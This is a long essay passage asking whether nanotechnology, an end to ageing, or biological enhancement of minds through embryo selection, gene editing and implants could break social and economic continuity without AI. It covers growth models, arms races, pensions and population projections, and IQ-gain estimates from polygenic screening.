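In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, Bostrom doubted that nanotechnology could cause a break without superintelligence, because of the design work involved. He expected progress to be very fast by the standards of the time, but he thought that designing complex machines and medical instruments would be a huge task, and that it would presumably be several years before nanotechnology made most things.

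Design would certainly be a problem. Engineers now design cars around steel sheets, bolts and rubber, and they would have to rethink most of a car to take advantage of a factory that could place every molecule. But people are better at managing complexity than Bostrom's argument suggests. Hanson observed in the same debate that groups already run systems that no single member understands. Engineers can design chips with billions of transistors, for example, because they reuse standard blocks. Designs for use inside the body would take longer, since doctors would have to test a new device on patients even if a factory could make it cheaply.

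Several years is also a short time compared with the decades that electricity took. If a new kind of factory made most of the world's goods within five years, legislatures and workers would have far less time to adjust than they did during the Industrial Revolution. Bostrom may well be right that the design work would prevent a singularity as he understood it, but institutions might still not adapt in time.

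People who predict much faster growth from nanotechnology often rely on a second technology too. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, linked the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's ideas to Hanson's forecast of an economy that might double every month or faster. But in the passages Treder quoted, the rapid doubling starts once machines can do almost all the tasks people do, and Hanson doesn't mention placing atoms. Treder also described the coming industrial revolution as a blend of machines, robotics and "supercomputer intelligence".

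More recent forecasts make this assumption explicit. Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of growth in *The industrial explosion* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories can double about once a year. Nanotechnology comes only in the third stage, after AI has taken over all mental work. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

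The second stage doesn't require any new manufacturing technology. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tested this with US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He assumed that AI and robots did all the work but that production methods stayed the same. Physical output could then double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for the time it takes to build things. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

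Binder's explanation is that nobody can manufacture workers. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, since there would be no one to staff many extra factories. If robots could staff them, owners could put most of their output into building more. The LessWrong post *AI industrial takeoff part 1* explains that growth would then depend on how fast physical capital could reproduce itself.

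On this evidence, automated labour with ordinary machines could cause explosive growth in physical output, but better machines without automated labour probably could not. Nanotechnology might still cut the doubling time from a year to weeks. Even the Foresight Institute essay on the singularity predicts that the next jump in growth will come from minds making more minds, and it associates machines making more machines with the Industrial Revolution.

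However, Binder's calculation does not require machines that can do everything people do. He points out that the growth rate does not depend on whether AI can replace lawyers, doctors or babysitters, because an economy growing at its maximum rate consists almost entirely of construction, machinery, materials and energy. Drexler's factory would, by design, automate a large part of this production, and its computers would only have to follow instructions.

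Living things also show that copying requires no intelligence. In a comment on *The industrial explosion*, one reader notes that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and suggests that engineers might breed biological robots the same way. The flies need no supervision, but all they do is turn fruit into more flies. An industry has to find ore, dig foundations in unfamiliar ground, connect power lines and deal with whatever goes wrong. Self-driving excavators might do some of this without being digital minds in any interesting sense, but more varied work would require more general abilities.

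Partial automation would face the same kind of bottleneck as it does with AI. Suppose nanofactories and fairly simple robots did 95% of the work of physical production. By the rule Binder uses, production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more people. Spread over ten years, that would be growth of 35% a year, though moving so many workers into a few occupations would also take time.

This growth would be in goods, measured roughly by weight and number. Binder does not convert his results into GDP because the prices of goods would collapse, which makes the growth test hard to apply to nanotechnology. If people had twenty times as many things but nurses, teachers and building land remained as scarce as before, spending would shift towards those, and world output would rise by much less than the quantity of goods.

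### Trade and weapons

A technology can also break institutions without raising growth for long. Treder counts severe economic disruption, and the social chaos that could follow, among the major risks of molecular manufacturing. Countries that depend heavily on factories are more exposed than the United States, where manufacturing is a small share of output. Clothing makes up more than four fifths of Bangladesh's exports. If customers could make clothes at home from a design and cheap chemicals, Bangladesh would lose most of its export income. It would also gain a cheap way to make goods, but perhaps few of its people could pay for them.

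Britain survived a similar disruption in the early nineteenth century, when machines ruined its handloom weavers and many of their families suffered badly, but that decline took decades. Exporters, shipping lines, ports, customs offices and retailers might all lose much of their business to nanofactories within the same few years. Governments would have to replace wages and taxes while their own income was falling. They might manage it, because the goods people needed would be cheap, but few governments have ever rebuilt so much at once.

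Licensing could slow this down. A government might restrict who owns the factories, or let anyone own one that only runs approved designs. Under the second policy, people could make shoes and medicines at home but not explosives. But somebody would have to enforce it, and since a factory could build another factory, one unlocked machine might be enough to supply a black market. A complete ban would give other countries and criminal groups a strong reason to develop the technology in secret.

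Molecular manufacturing could also produce weapons, which are harder to adapt to than cheap clothes. Drexler wrote in 2003 that, in a competitive world, failing to develop it would amount to unilateral disarmament. Binder calculates that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If factories doubled every day, a ten-day lead would mean about a thousand times the production. Limited energy and materials would slow the doubling, but a country could not count on this slowdown if its rival's arms factories had just started copying themselves.

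Arms control would be difficult too. Inspectors can watch for nuclear weapons partly because enriching uranium takes large plants and special equipment, but they could hardly search every building for a desk-sized factory. Governments worked out rules of nuclear deterrence over several decades, while only a few states had the weapons. With molecular manufacturing, they might have months to do the same among many more armed groups. If they failed, states might lose their ability to protect people and enforce laws, which would be a break in institutions.

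Weapons are also how nanotechnology would come closest to meeting the other tests. Drexler warned of the dangers in 1986, so they would not surprise anyone who had read him, but it is much harder to predict which states would survive a nanotechnology arms race. People would still make the decisions, but the factories could allow a small group to defeat a large state, and decisions would then pass to different people very suddenly. The group would need people to design and operate its weapons, though far fewer than an army and its suppliers employ today.

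The design problem protects societies less from an arms race than from rapid change in the rest of the economy. Bostrom expected replacing most of what people buy to take years because engineers would have to redesign many thousands of products. But a government would need only one good weapon design and a factory that could copy the weapon to start an arms race.

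## Would an end to ageing break social continuity?

An end to ageing would remove a limit that every society has taken for granted, but it would not create new minds or cheaper machines. The disruption would depend on what medicine achieved. Doctors might only lengthen healthy life, so that people fell ill later but died at about the same ages as now. Or they might slow ageing, so that a person of 80 had the body of a 65-year-old today. *Tragedy and delight* points out that slower ageing would both reduce illness at any given age and lengthen life, perhaps by a great deal.

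Or doctors might stop ageing altogether. People would still die in accidents, wars and murders. But somebody whose risk of death stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly that of a young adult in a rich country, would live for 1,000 years on average. Most arguments about a break in history concern this last possibility.

### Escape velocity

The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argues that people could live much longer even before ageing is completely cured. At the ages when most people die, the risk of death rises by about 10% with each extra year of age. De Grey (2004) pointed out in *Escape Velocity* that if better treatments cut the risk at every age by about 10% a year, a person's risk would stay roughly constant as they grew older. A woman of 70 with a 2% risk of dying within the year would normally face a risk of about 5% at 80 and 13% at 90. At this rate of progress, known as escape velocity,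 her risk would still be 2% at 90, and she could expect to live another 50 years.

The first treatments would only have to keep people healthy until researchers developed better ones. De Grey supposed that they might lengthen healthy life by 30%, or about 20 years. People who were already frail when the first treatments came would gain only a few decades, while those slightly younger would never become frail. He concluded that if treatments kept improving, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150.

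Medicine for old people has never improved nearly this fast. For Swedish women aged 85, the risk of dying within a year fell from about 17% in 1950 to 7% in 2018, a decline of 1.3% a year. Progress would have to be about seven times as fast, and stay that fast for as long as people wanted to keep living.

De Grey calls the point at which treatments start to outpace ageing the "Methuselarity", after the longest-lived man in the Bible. In Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* (2009), he described escape velocity as similar to the singularity, "though subtly different". One difference is that an intelligence explosion has to speed up, whereas progress against ageing could slow down once people passed the Methuselarity, because each improvement would give researchers more time to find the next.

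De Grey does not think longer lives would cause a singularity in the stronger sense of a future nobody can foresee. Futurismic's *Aubrey de Grey on the Singularity* quotes him as saying that only self-improving digital computer systems could cause one, because without them human intelligence limits how fast technology improves. The futurist Michael Anissimov likewise thought life extension had very little to do with the singularity, according to Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity*. Both men nevertheless expected people to live much longer.

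### What human trials had shown by 2026

Nobody has yet shown that a treatment slows ageing as a whole in people. *The Geroscience Perspective on One Health* notes that it is still uncertain whether anti-ageing drugs would be safe, whether they would work, and how much they would lengthen life. Results in people so far are small. In a Swiss trial that Heike Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported in 2025, older people who took omega-3 supplements for three years aged about three or four months less by some chemical markers on their DNA. Those markers change with age, but it is unclear how well a change in them predicts a longer life.

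Cellular reprogramming is more ambitious. Nearly every cell in the body carries the same DNA, but different types of cell use different genes, and the pattern of use changes with age. Researchers try to restore a younger pattern without changing the cell's type. Ledford reported in *World-first* (June 2026) that doctors had treated the first person in a clinical trial of the method.

The treatment, ER-100, comes from the American company Life Biosciences. Doctors inject a harmless virus into the eye to carry three genes into the nerve cells that glaucoma damages. Refractor's *Anti-aging gene therapy makes old cells young again in landmark human trial* explains that cells can lose their identity or turn cancerous if they run these genes for too long. The company therefore left out a fourth gene with strong links to cancer. The three genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, which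 NDTV's *Sci-Fi Becomes Reality* calls the chemical "on switch". In earlier experiments, the method restored some vision in mice and monkeys.

Inc. Russia reports the first results, from three of about 18 planned patients. None had a serious adverse reaction in the first 56 days, and two could see somewhat better in parts of their visual field. Three patients are too few to tell a real effect from the ordinary variation between eye tests. Even a clear success would rejuvenate only one kind of cell in one organ, far short of a 10% annual fall in the risk of death.

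### Population without deaths

Long-run population growth depends much more on births than on deaths, so ending ageing would not necessarily cause overpopulation, which is the oldest objection to it. Suppose that nobody dies and every woman has one child. Each generation is then half the size of the last, so the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches but never exceeds twice the size of the first generation. If every woman has two children, every generation is as large as the first, and the population grows by one generation every 30 years or so. Growth becomes exponential only if each woman has more than two children.

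| Years after the first generation | One child per woman | Two children | Three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 1.9 | 4 | 8.1 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 11 | 171 |

Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010), in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging*, made more realistic projections. They took Sweden's 2005 population of about 9 million, with its low birth rate, and projected it a century ahead under different assumptions about ageing. More, in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, gives their figures:

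| Assumption | Change in Sweden's population by 2105 |
|---|---|
| People age as they do now | down by a third |
| Ageing stops at 60 for a tenth of people | down 28% |
| Ageing stops at 60 for a tenth of people, and another 1% join each year until only 5% still refuse | down 13.5% |
| Ageing stops at 60 for everyone | up 22% |
| From 40 onwards, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a ten-year-old | up 47% |

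Even the last increase is modest. World population nearly quadrupled in the twentieth century, and most institutions survived that.

The Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey helped to found, sponsored the study, and More himself campaigns for longer lives. Fight Aging!'s *A Reminder That Overpopulation Will Never Be an Issue* mentions the sponsorship while claiming that the study settled the matter. Sponsorship doesn't make the arithmetic wrong, but the result depends heavily on the choice of Sweden. In a country where women have four children each, every generation is twice the size of the last, and an end to deaths from ageing would add to already fast growth.

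The projections also assume that women stop having children at about the same ages as now. A treatment that stopped ageing might keep them fertile. If every couple had one child every 50 years indefinitely, the population would grow by about 1% a year and double every 70 years. That growth would be unsustainable over a few centuries, so governments might limit births. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* treats this risk as a reason for people to give up the treatment.

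Others would accept the limits. The philosopher John Harris suggested that if overpopulation became a problem, it might be better to restrict births than lives, and some members of the public seem to agree. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that 69% of 198 British people surveyed preferred a world of 2 million people who lived to 100 over one of 64 million who lived to 75. The preference for fewer, longer lives began to reverse at about 150 years. These pressures would take generations to build up, so people would have time to argue about them.

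### Pensions

Pensions would come under strain much sooner. Somebody who works from 25 to 65 and dies at 85 works two years for every year of retirement. If people lived to 105 and still retired at 65, they would work only one year for each year of retirement. To keep the old ratio, they would have to work until about 78. France had months of strikes in 2023 when its government raised the pension age from 62 to 64.

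If ageing stopped altogether, pension funds' liabilities would rise almost at once. At an interest rate of 3%, a fund needs about 15 euros today to pay someone one euro a year for 20 years, and 33 euros to pay it forever. At 1%, the figures are 18 and 100 euros. Funds and insurers that had promised incomes for life could therefore become insolvent as soon as their accountants accepted that the treatment worked, decades before anyone reached an unusual age. Companies that sell life insurance would gain, but probably not by enough to cover the losses.

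De Grey replies that pensions exist because old people are frail, and that without ageing no one would be frail. He expected the end of retirement benefits to be the greatest economic change, and a windfall for governments. He seems right about the money, but people who had paid for a pension for 40 years would object to losing it. A government might have to buy them out, perhaps with one long paid break every few decades.

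Work has already begun to shift towards older people. According to the IMF's *The Longevity Dividend* (2025), people over 50 accounted for 90% of the growth in Europe's workforce over the past decade, or 17 million workers. *Faster Increases in Human Life Expectancy Could Lead to Slower Population Aging* proposes counting people as old when their remaining life expectancy falls below 15 years, rather than when they turn 65. By that measure, faster gains in life expectancy make Germany's population age more slowly, and at escape velocity most people would never count as old.

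Parliaments, courts, schools and marriage have survived a rough doubling of life expectancy since 1900. This is encouraging, but only up to a point, because the gains at first came mostly from saving children and working-age adults. Fight Aging!'s *Most Gains in Life Expectancy are Now Realized Late in Life* cites research which found that less than 20% of the earlier gains came after the age of 65, compared with more than 75% now. Children who survive grow up to work, but supporting pensioners for longer usually costs more, unless they are healthy enough to work in the extra years.

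Economists therefore put a high value on extra years of health. In *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021), Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth 38 trillion dollars, and that adding ten years would be worth 367 trillion. They also found that improving health in old age is worth more than extending life without improving health. Sinclair has a stake in the subject as a co-founder of Life Biosciences.

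These enormous figures measure what people would be willing to pay for longer and healthier lives, and are not forecasts of output. In *Substantial Health And Economic Returns From Delayed Aging*, Goldman, Cutler and colleagues (2013) valued 2.2 more years of mostly healthy life at 7.1 trillion dollars over 50 years, an average of about 140 billion dollars a year, or roughly 1% of American output in 2010.

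### Rulers, owners and professors who never leave

When people die, their property and power also pass to new people. An ageless owner could keep a fortune for ever, and heirs might wait for centuries. At a real return of 3% a year, money left alone for 200 years would grow about 370-fold.

However, societies have already dealt with owners that never die. In 1279 Edward I of England restricted gifts of land to the Church, partly because the Church never died and so never owed the fees that lords collected when a tenant's heir took over. Companies and universities can also outlive everyone who works for them. Governments could tax large fortunes every few decades instead of at death, unless the owners had become powerful enough by then to stop them.

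Promotion would slow down too. An organisation with 100 senior posts and careers of 40 years has a vacancy about every five months. If careers lasted 400 years, it would have one every four years. Employers could set fixed terms, as many universities already do for their deans, and ambitious people could found new organisations. Ageless workers might also get bored and leave.

Criminal law would need less change. A life sentence could last a thousand years, longer than most judges intended, but legislatures could replace life sentences with fixed terms. Norway already limits most prison sentences to 21 years.

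Dictators are harder to deal with. Spain became a democracy only after Francisco Franco died in 1975, and China changed course after Mao Zedong died in 1976. An end to ageing would not protect a ruler from coups, revolts or assassins. If he had a 5% risk of losing power each year, he would last 20 years on average, and only about one in a hundred such rulers would still be in office after 90 years. But the risk varies from one ruler to another, so those still in power after a century would mostly be the ones best at keeping it, and their subjects could no longer count on outliving them.

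Science offers some evidence about what happens when leading figures die. The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea on the life sciences. They followed the subfields of 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, half of them by the age of 61, and compared these with similar subfields whose eminent researchers had lived.

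After a star died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, while people who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure who was still alive. Stars had apparently not kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

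The comparison is fair because the researchers who died had still been productive, as ageless ones presumably would be. It suggests that some fields would be slower to take new directions if nobody died. But the effect on the total number of papers was small and uncertain, a rise of about 5%, and that count excluded the papers the stars would have written had they lived. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to other sciences, and note that earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. If nobody died, universities could still make room for new directions by asking their stars to change subjects every 30 years.

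### Fukuyama's posthuman stage

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued more broadly in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that the greatest danger of biotechnology was that it might alter human nature and so move people into a "posthuman" stage of history. In his view, equal rights depend on a nature that all people share, including typical emotions and a typical course of life. Mood-altering drugs, longer lives and genetic engineering could each change that nature, and liberal democracy might then lose its foundation. He also worried that older generations would block younger ones, and that medicine might keep people alive but dependent for decades.

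Long dependence is a good objection to medicine that lengthens life without preserving health, but not to ending ageing. The claim about human nature is also weaker for longer life than for genetic engineering. A woman of 150 with the body of a 30-year-old would presumably still feel jealousy, love her children and resent unfair treatment. Bostrom (2007), in *The Future of Humanity*, agrees with Fukuyama that a transformation of human biology would be a fundamental change, and lists "posthumanity" as one of four broad kinds of future, with extinction, recurrent collapse and a plateau. Longer life probably would not amount to such a transformation unless the same science also raised intelligence.

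Fukuyama's concern for equality is more serious if only some people can get the treatment. De Grey feared that if access to rejuvenation were as limited as access to AIDS drugs was in 2004, the result would be large-scale violence. AIDS drugs later became far cheaper, and most people who need them now get them, but millions died before that happened. Governments would have a stronger financial reason to pay for rejuvenation than for AIDS drugs, because it would turn pensioners into taxpayers. People in poor countries might still wait decades for a treatment they knew others were getting.

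### Applying the four tests

An end to ageing would fail the growth test. People over 65 make up about a fifth of the population in rich countries, and workers about half. If everyone over 65 went back to work, the workforce would grow by about two fifths. Over 20 years, that would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth, and then the boost would end. Researchers with longer careers might have more ideas, but nobody could copy the researchers themselves.

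Demographers can calculate populations and pension costs reasonably well, but they have no evidence about how people would behave in their third century of life, or what would happen to marriage, if ageing ended. In *Opportunities and challenges of a world with negligible senescence*, Hughes, Kuhn and colleagues (2015) used a global computer model to explore the consequences, and expected great benefits along with "complex sociopolitical rebalancing". That forecast describes the change in broad terms but leaves nearly all the political details open.

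Even if a treatment for ageing arrived suddenly, a person who was then 80 could not turn 150 for another 70 years. This would give institutions an advantage they lack with AI or nanotechnology. Legislatures would have decades to watch problems develop and to revise inheritance, sentencing and terms of office. After two or three centuries, the accumulated changes might be as complete as those of the Industrial Revolution, but people would probably have adjusted to them piecemeal, as they did then.

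People's expectations about how long they will live could change much faster than the population's ages, as the pension funds' accounts show. De Grey predicted "pandemonium" before any treatment for humans existed, starting when a laboratory tripled the remaining lifespan of mice that had already lived two thirds of their normal lives. He expected people to then avoid dangerous but necessary jobs and spend heavily on medical care, in the hope of surviving until the treatment arrived. In 2004 he said there was a high probability of producing such mice within ten years if the research received about 100 million dollars a year, but nobody had done so by 2014.

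His prediction probably overestimates how strongly people respond to distant health benefits, since many continue to smoke. People would respond more strongly to a convincing result in humans, and a government might then have only months to rescue its pension funds. But governments have rescued banks that quickly, and in this case the population would be about to become healthier.

On the decisions test, ordinary human beings would remain in charge. Democratic leaders would still face elections and term limits. In dictatorships, the same few people might hold power much longer than any ruler has so far.

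## Could biology produce superhuman minds without computers?

Longer lives would leave people's minds much as they are, but biology might also improve the minds themselves, which was one of Vinge's four routes to a singularity. This is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a singularity requires digital minds, because the new minds it depends on could be living brains. Every biological route would still need computers, since geneticists use them to analyse DNA, but only as tools for producing those brains.

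Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not obviously depend on machines. In *SRG 4*, an online discussion of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one reader rewrote the argument with "person" in place of "machine". In that version, a person who surpassed everyone else at all intellectual work could produce even better people, who could then do the same.

Another reader replied that nobody, however intelligent, would have time to become an expert in every field. A third pointed out that an improvement may need more than its inventor has, just as a wasp far cleverer than all other wasps could still be unable to build a simple computer. The wasp objection also applies to Good's machines, but lack of time mostly limits people, since a machine's owner could make one copy for each field.

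### Pearce's loop

The philosopher David Pearce gives the most ambitious version of this loop in his 2012 essay *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He does not expect it to work through parents choosing their children's genes. Each generation could design a cleverer one that way, but he thinks the gains would build up over "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", which he calls a momentous discontinuity but "not a BioSingularity".

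Pearce relies instead on adults who edit their own genes. They would start with single genes, go on to hundreds, and use stem cells to grow more brain tissue. Software would simulate each change before they made it, and every improvement in their thinking would help them design the next. Only a few would need to understand DNA in detail, because they could write editing programs for everyone else.

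Pearce acknowledges the difficulties. In 1999 researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, which improved their learning but apparently also made them more sensitive to pain. Somebody who copied the experiment might then alter a second gene to dull the pain, and a third to correct the effects of the second. Proper trials of such changes would take decades, and ethics committees would probably reject most of them. Pearce expects people to make the changes anyway, just as they take illegal drugs.

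His argument depends on editing adults because that avoids the wait for a child to grow up. However, many of the genes linked to intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them in an adult might achieve little. It could also take years to find out whether a treatment had worked, and longer for the enhanced person to learn enough biology to improve the treatment. By contrast, a programmer can change a copy of an AI system, test it and delete it in one afternoon.

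Pearce makes this comparison himself, noting that software is "copyable without limit" and easy to edit and test. He answers that people will use narrow AI, which does particular tasks well, to speed up their own improvement. He may be right, but his intelligence explosion would then depend on better computers.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is much less ambitious, and companies already sell it. Doctors create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a laboratory reads the DNA of a few cells from each, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. For traits such as IQ, the parents rely on a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of small DNA differences, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the trait in large studies.

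The average gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with a random one, is

E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2).

Here R² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains, and 15 points is the standard deviation of IQ. R² is halved because siblings' scores have only half the variance of unrelated people's scores. E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, or how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos should be.

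For ten embryos, E(n) is about 1.54. If the score explains 5% of the variance, √(0.05/2) is about 0.158, and the gain is 1.54 × 15 × 0.158, or about 3.7 points. If it explains 50%, the gain is about 11.5 points.

| Embryos | R² = 5% | R² = 19% | R² = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.0 | 24.3 |

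Selecting from more embryos brings diminishing returns. Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of 10 only about doubles the gain, whereas a score that explained ten times as much of the variance would roughly triple it.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom gave the first well-known estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated 10 million couples and assumed that siblings' IQs had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is equivalent to setting R² to 50%. Selecting the best of ten embryos gave a gain of 11.5 points.

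The much lower figures come from *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used an existing genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired DNA from these men at random, simulated the embryos each pair could have produced, and picked the embryo with the best score. The gain averaged about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, the typical number from one round of IVF.

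The two estimates use essentially the same mathematics, but they differ because Shulman and Bostrom assumed that a score could capture all of the genetic influence on IQ. The dispute is therefore about how well scores will eventually predict IQ. Karavani and colleagues expected a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos if researchers could study about 10 million people. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis, puts the maximum gain from scores based on common DNA differences at 9 points, while the critique *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts it at 6.

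The average gain is also a poor guide to the result for any one family. Karavani and colleagues worked through a case in which using a fairly good score to choose among ten embryos raised the expected IQ from 100 to 106. The child's IQ would still have a 95% chance of falling between 88 and 125, and about a one-in-four chance of being below average.

They also checked the method on height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. The score predicted height far better than any score predicts IQ, but the child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families. In five families, that child was shorter than the family average.

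Parents usually care about more than one trait, which reduces the gain further. If they give equal weight to T unrelated traits, the gain in each falls by a factor of √T, so selecting for four traits halves it.

### What companies claimed in 2026

In September 2026 the American company Nucleus Genomics announced a service that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points", its estimate of the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that the company's white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points. The company says its score explains 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, and the formula does give 7 points with that figure.

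The 19% is the disputed part of the claim. Nucleus used data from about 500,000 people, but says it has reached the gain that Karavani and colleagues expected from about 10 million. The gain it claims also exceeds the 6-point limit in *Science fictions*.

Some of the discrepancy may come from an adjustment the company made because its IQ test was imprecise. If only 60% of the variance in test scores reflected lasting ability, a predictor that explained 11% of the variance in test scores would explain 19% of the variance in ability. Such an adjustment is legitimate, but the result depends on estimating the test's precision correctly.

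The American advertising industry's own watchdog was not convinced that Nucleus could identify the smartest embryo, and a week before the launch it recommended that the company stop implying this. Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening of embryos.

Other companies sell similar services, including Genomic Prediction, Orchid and Herasight, according to Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. Stein (2026) reports in *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* that Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, notes that most of the evidence on polygenic screening comes from models rather than from children. The children whose parents chose them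 with these new scores are still too young for anyone to know how well the predictions worked.

### Many generations in a laboratory

Even a gain of 11.5 points would leave nearly all the children well within the present human range. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They thought that very large changes would require eggs and sperm made from stem cells. With these, a laboratory could repeat the selection without waiting for anybody to grow up:

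1. Test a number of embryos and keep those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into eggs and sperm, within about six months.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are as large as desired.

Ten rounds would take about five years and add 115 IQ points at 11.5 points a round, or 37 at 3.7. Both totals are too high, because each round of selection leaves less variation for the next. But EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. Only about one person in a billion would have an IQ above 190, which is six standard deviations above the average. IQ ranks people against others who took the same tests, so nobody knows what a score of 215 would mean.

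Nobody can yet do this in humans. Japanese researchers have bred mice from eggs they grew from stem cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of human skin cells into donated eggs and made the eggs discard about half the chromosomes, as a normal egg does. The team fertilised these eggs, but the embryos had abnormal chromosomes. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first birth from lab-made eggs or sperm in the 2030s.

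The bioethicist Robert Sparrow calls breeding of this kind "in vitro eugenics", according to the abstract in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*. The children would have no parents in the usual sense, only distant genetic ancestors who had donated cells. A programme would need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the people who raised them. This would probably put parents off the method, though it might matter less to a government that wanted brilliant scientists.

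A worse problem is that the breeders couldn't check whether their selection was working as they went. Scientists derive the scores from living people, and a score that predicts small differences among them may fail for combinations of genes that nobody has had. The laboratory could produce ten generations in five years, but it would then have to wait another twenty to find out whether the scores had been right.

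### Chromosomes and gene editing

Some recent proposals would make a large genetic change in one step. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* recommends research on choosing chromosomes individually, instead of accepting whatever combination an embryo has. Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, so two parents could produce 2^46, or about 70 trillion, combinations, even if paired chromosomes never exchanged segments.

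A laboratory that could pick the better chromosome in all 46 cases would raise IQ by an average of about 41 points if the score explained half the variance in IQ, and about 13 points if it explained 5%. These figures assume that the differences affecting IQ are spread evenly among the chromosomes. Either gain is 3.5 times the gain from choosing among ten embryos. But somebody would first have to develop a way to move whole human chromosomes between cells without damaging them.

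Gene editing would change the DNA of an embryo directly. *Embryo editing for intelligence* (2016) points out that, unlike selection, it can work on a single embryo. But selection can use DNA differences that are merely correlated with higher IQ, while editing has to target the ones that cause it, which are harder to identify. A typical difference also has a tiny effect. If each edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 20 points would take 100 edits. If each of those edits had a 1% chance of doing serious damage, only about 37% of embryos would avoid it.

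The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, and a court later sent him to prison. In 2025 the American start-ups Preventive and Manhattan Genomics said they would work on embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Advocates hope for much more, and *How to Make Superbabies* predicts engineered children who would have the intellect to do Nobel-prize-worthy research, live decades longer than their peers and rarely suffer from depression. Nobody has shown that this is possible, even in animals. Animal experiments can reveal side effects, but they can't test whether editing would produce that kind of human intellect.

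### Implants

Brain-computer interfaces would not require waiting for a new generation to grow up, since surgeons can implant them in adults. They already help some paralysed people to control a computer or a robot arm. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, turned the attempted speech of two paralysed women into text at 62 and 78 words a minute. This was a great gain for the women, but it was less than half the speed of ordinary conversation, which is about 160 words a minute.

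According to *SRG 4*'s summary of his book, Bostrom thought implants were unlikely to produce superintelligence, partly because healthy people already have eyes, ears and hands, which are hard to improve on and don't need surgery. The brain would probably remain the bottleneck, because a reader who received text ten times faster would still have to understand it. People also couldn't simply download knowledge from one another, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. These are good reasons to expect implants to help patients much more than healthy people. If an implant did produce superhuman results, it would probably be by connecting its user to a powerful AI, and most of the superior thinking would then happen in the computer.

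### Twenty years against a few minutes

A genetically enhanced child would take twenty years or more to grow up and finish an education, whereas an engineer can copy a trained AI system onto another computer in minutes. Cloning wouldn't avoid this delay, because a clone of a brilliant physicist would still have to learn physics.

This delay makes explosive growth through children almost impossible. An economy that grows by 30% a year becomes about 700 times as large in 25 years. If better people were the only source of growth, each generation would have to be about 700 times as productive as its parents. Even if each generation were ten times as productive as the last, which would be astonishing, growth would be only about 10% a year.

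Breeding embryos in the laboratory can produce a new generation every six months, but the resulting people would still have to grow up before they could invent better methods. In the meantime, ordinary scientists could go on improving the methods, and each year's children might be more capable than the last. If so, after an initial wait of about twenty years, more capable adults would arrive every year.

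The delay therefore rules out a sudden break, but not necessarily a slow one. Parents and teachers would notice unusual children long before those children ran laboratories or governments, and legislatures would have one or two decades to respond. The Industrial Revolution also gave people decades to respond, yet it eventually replaced most of the old order.

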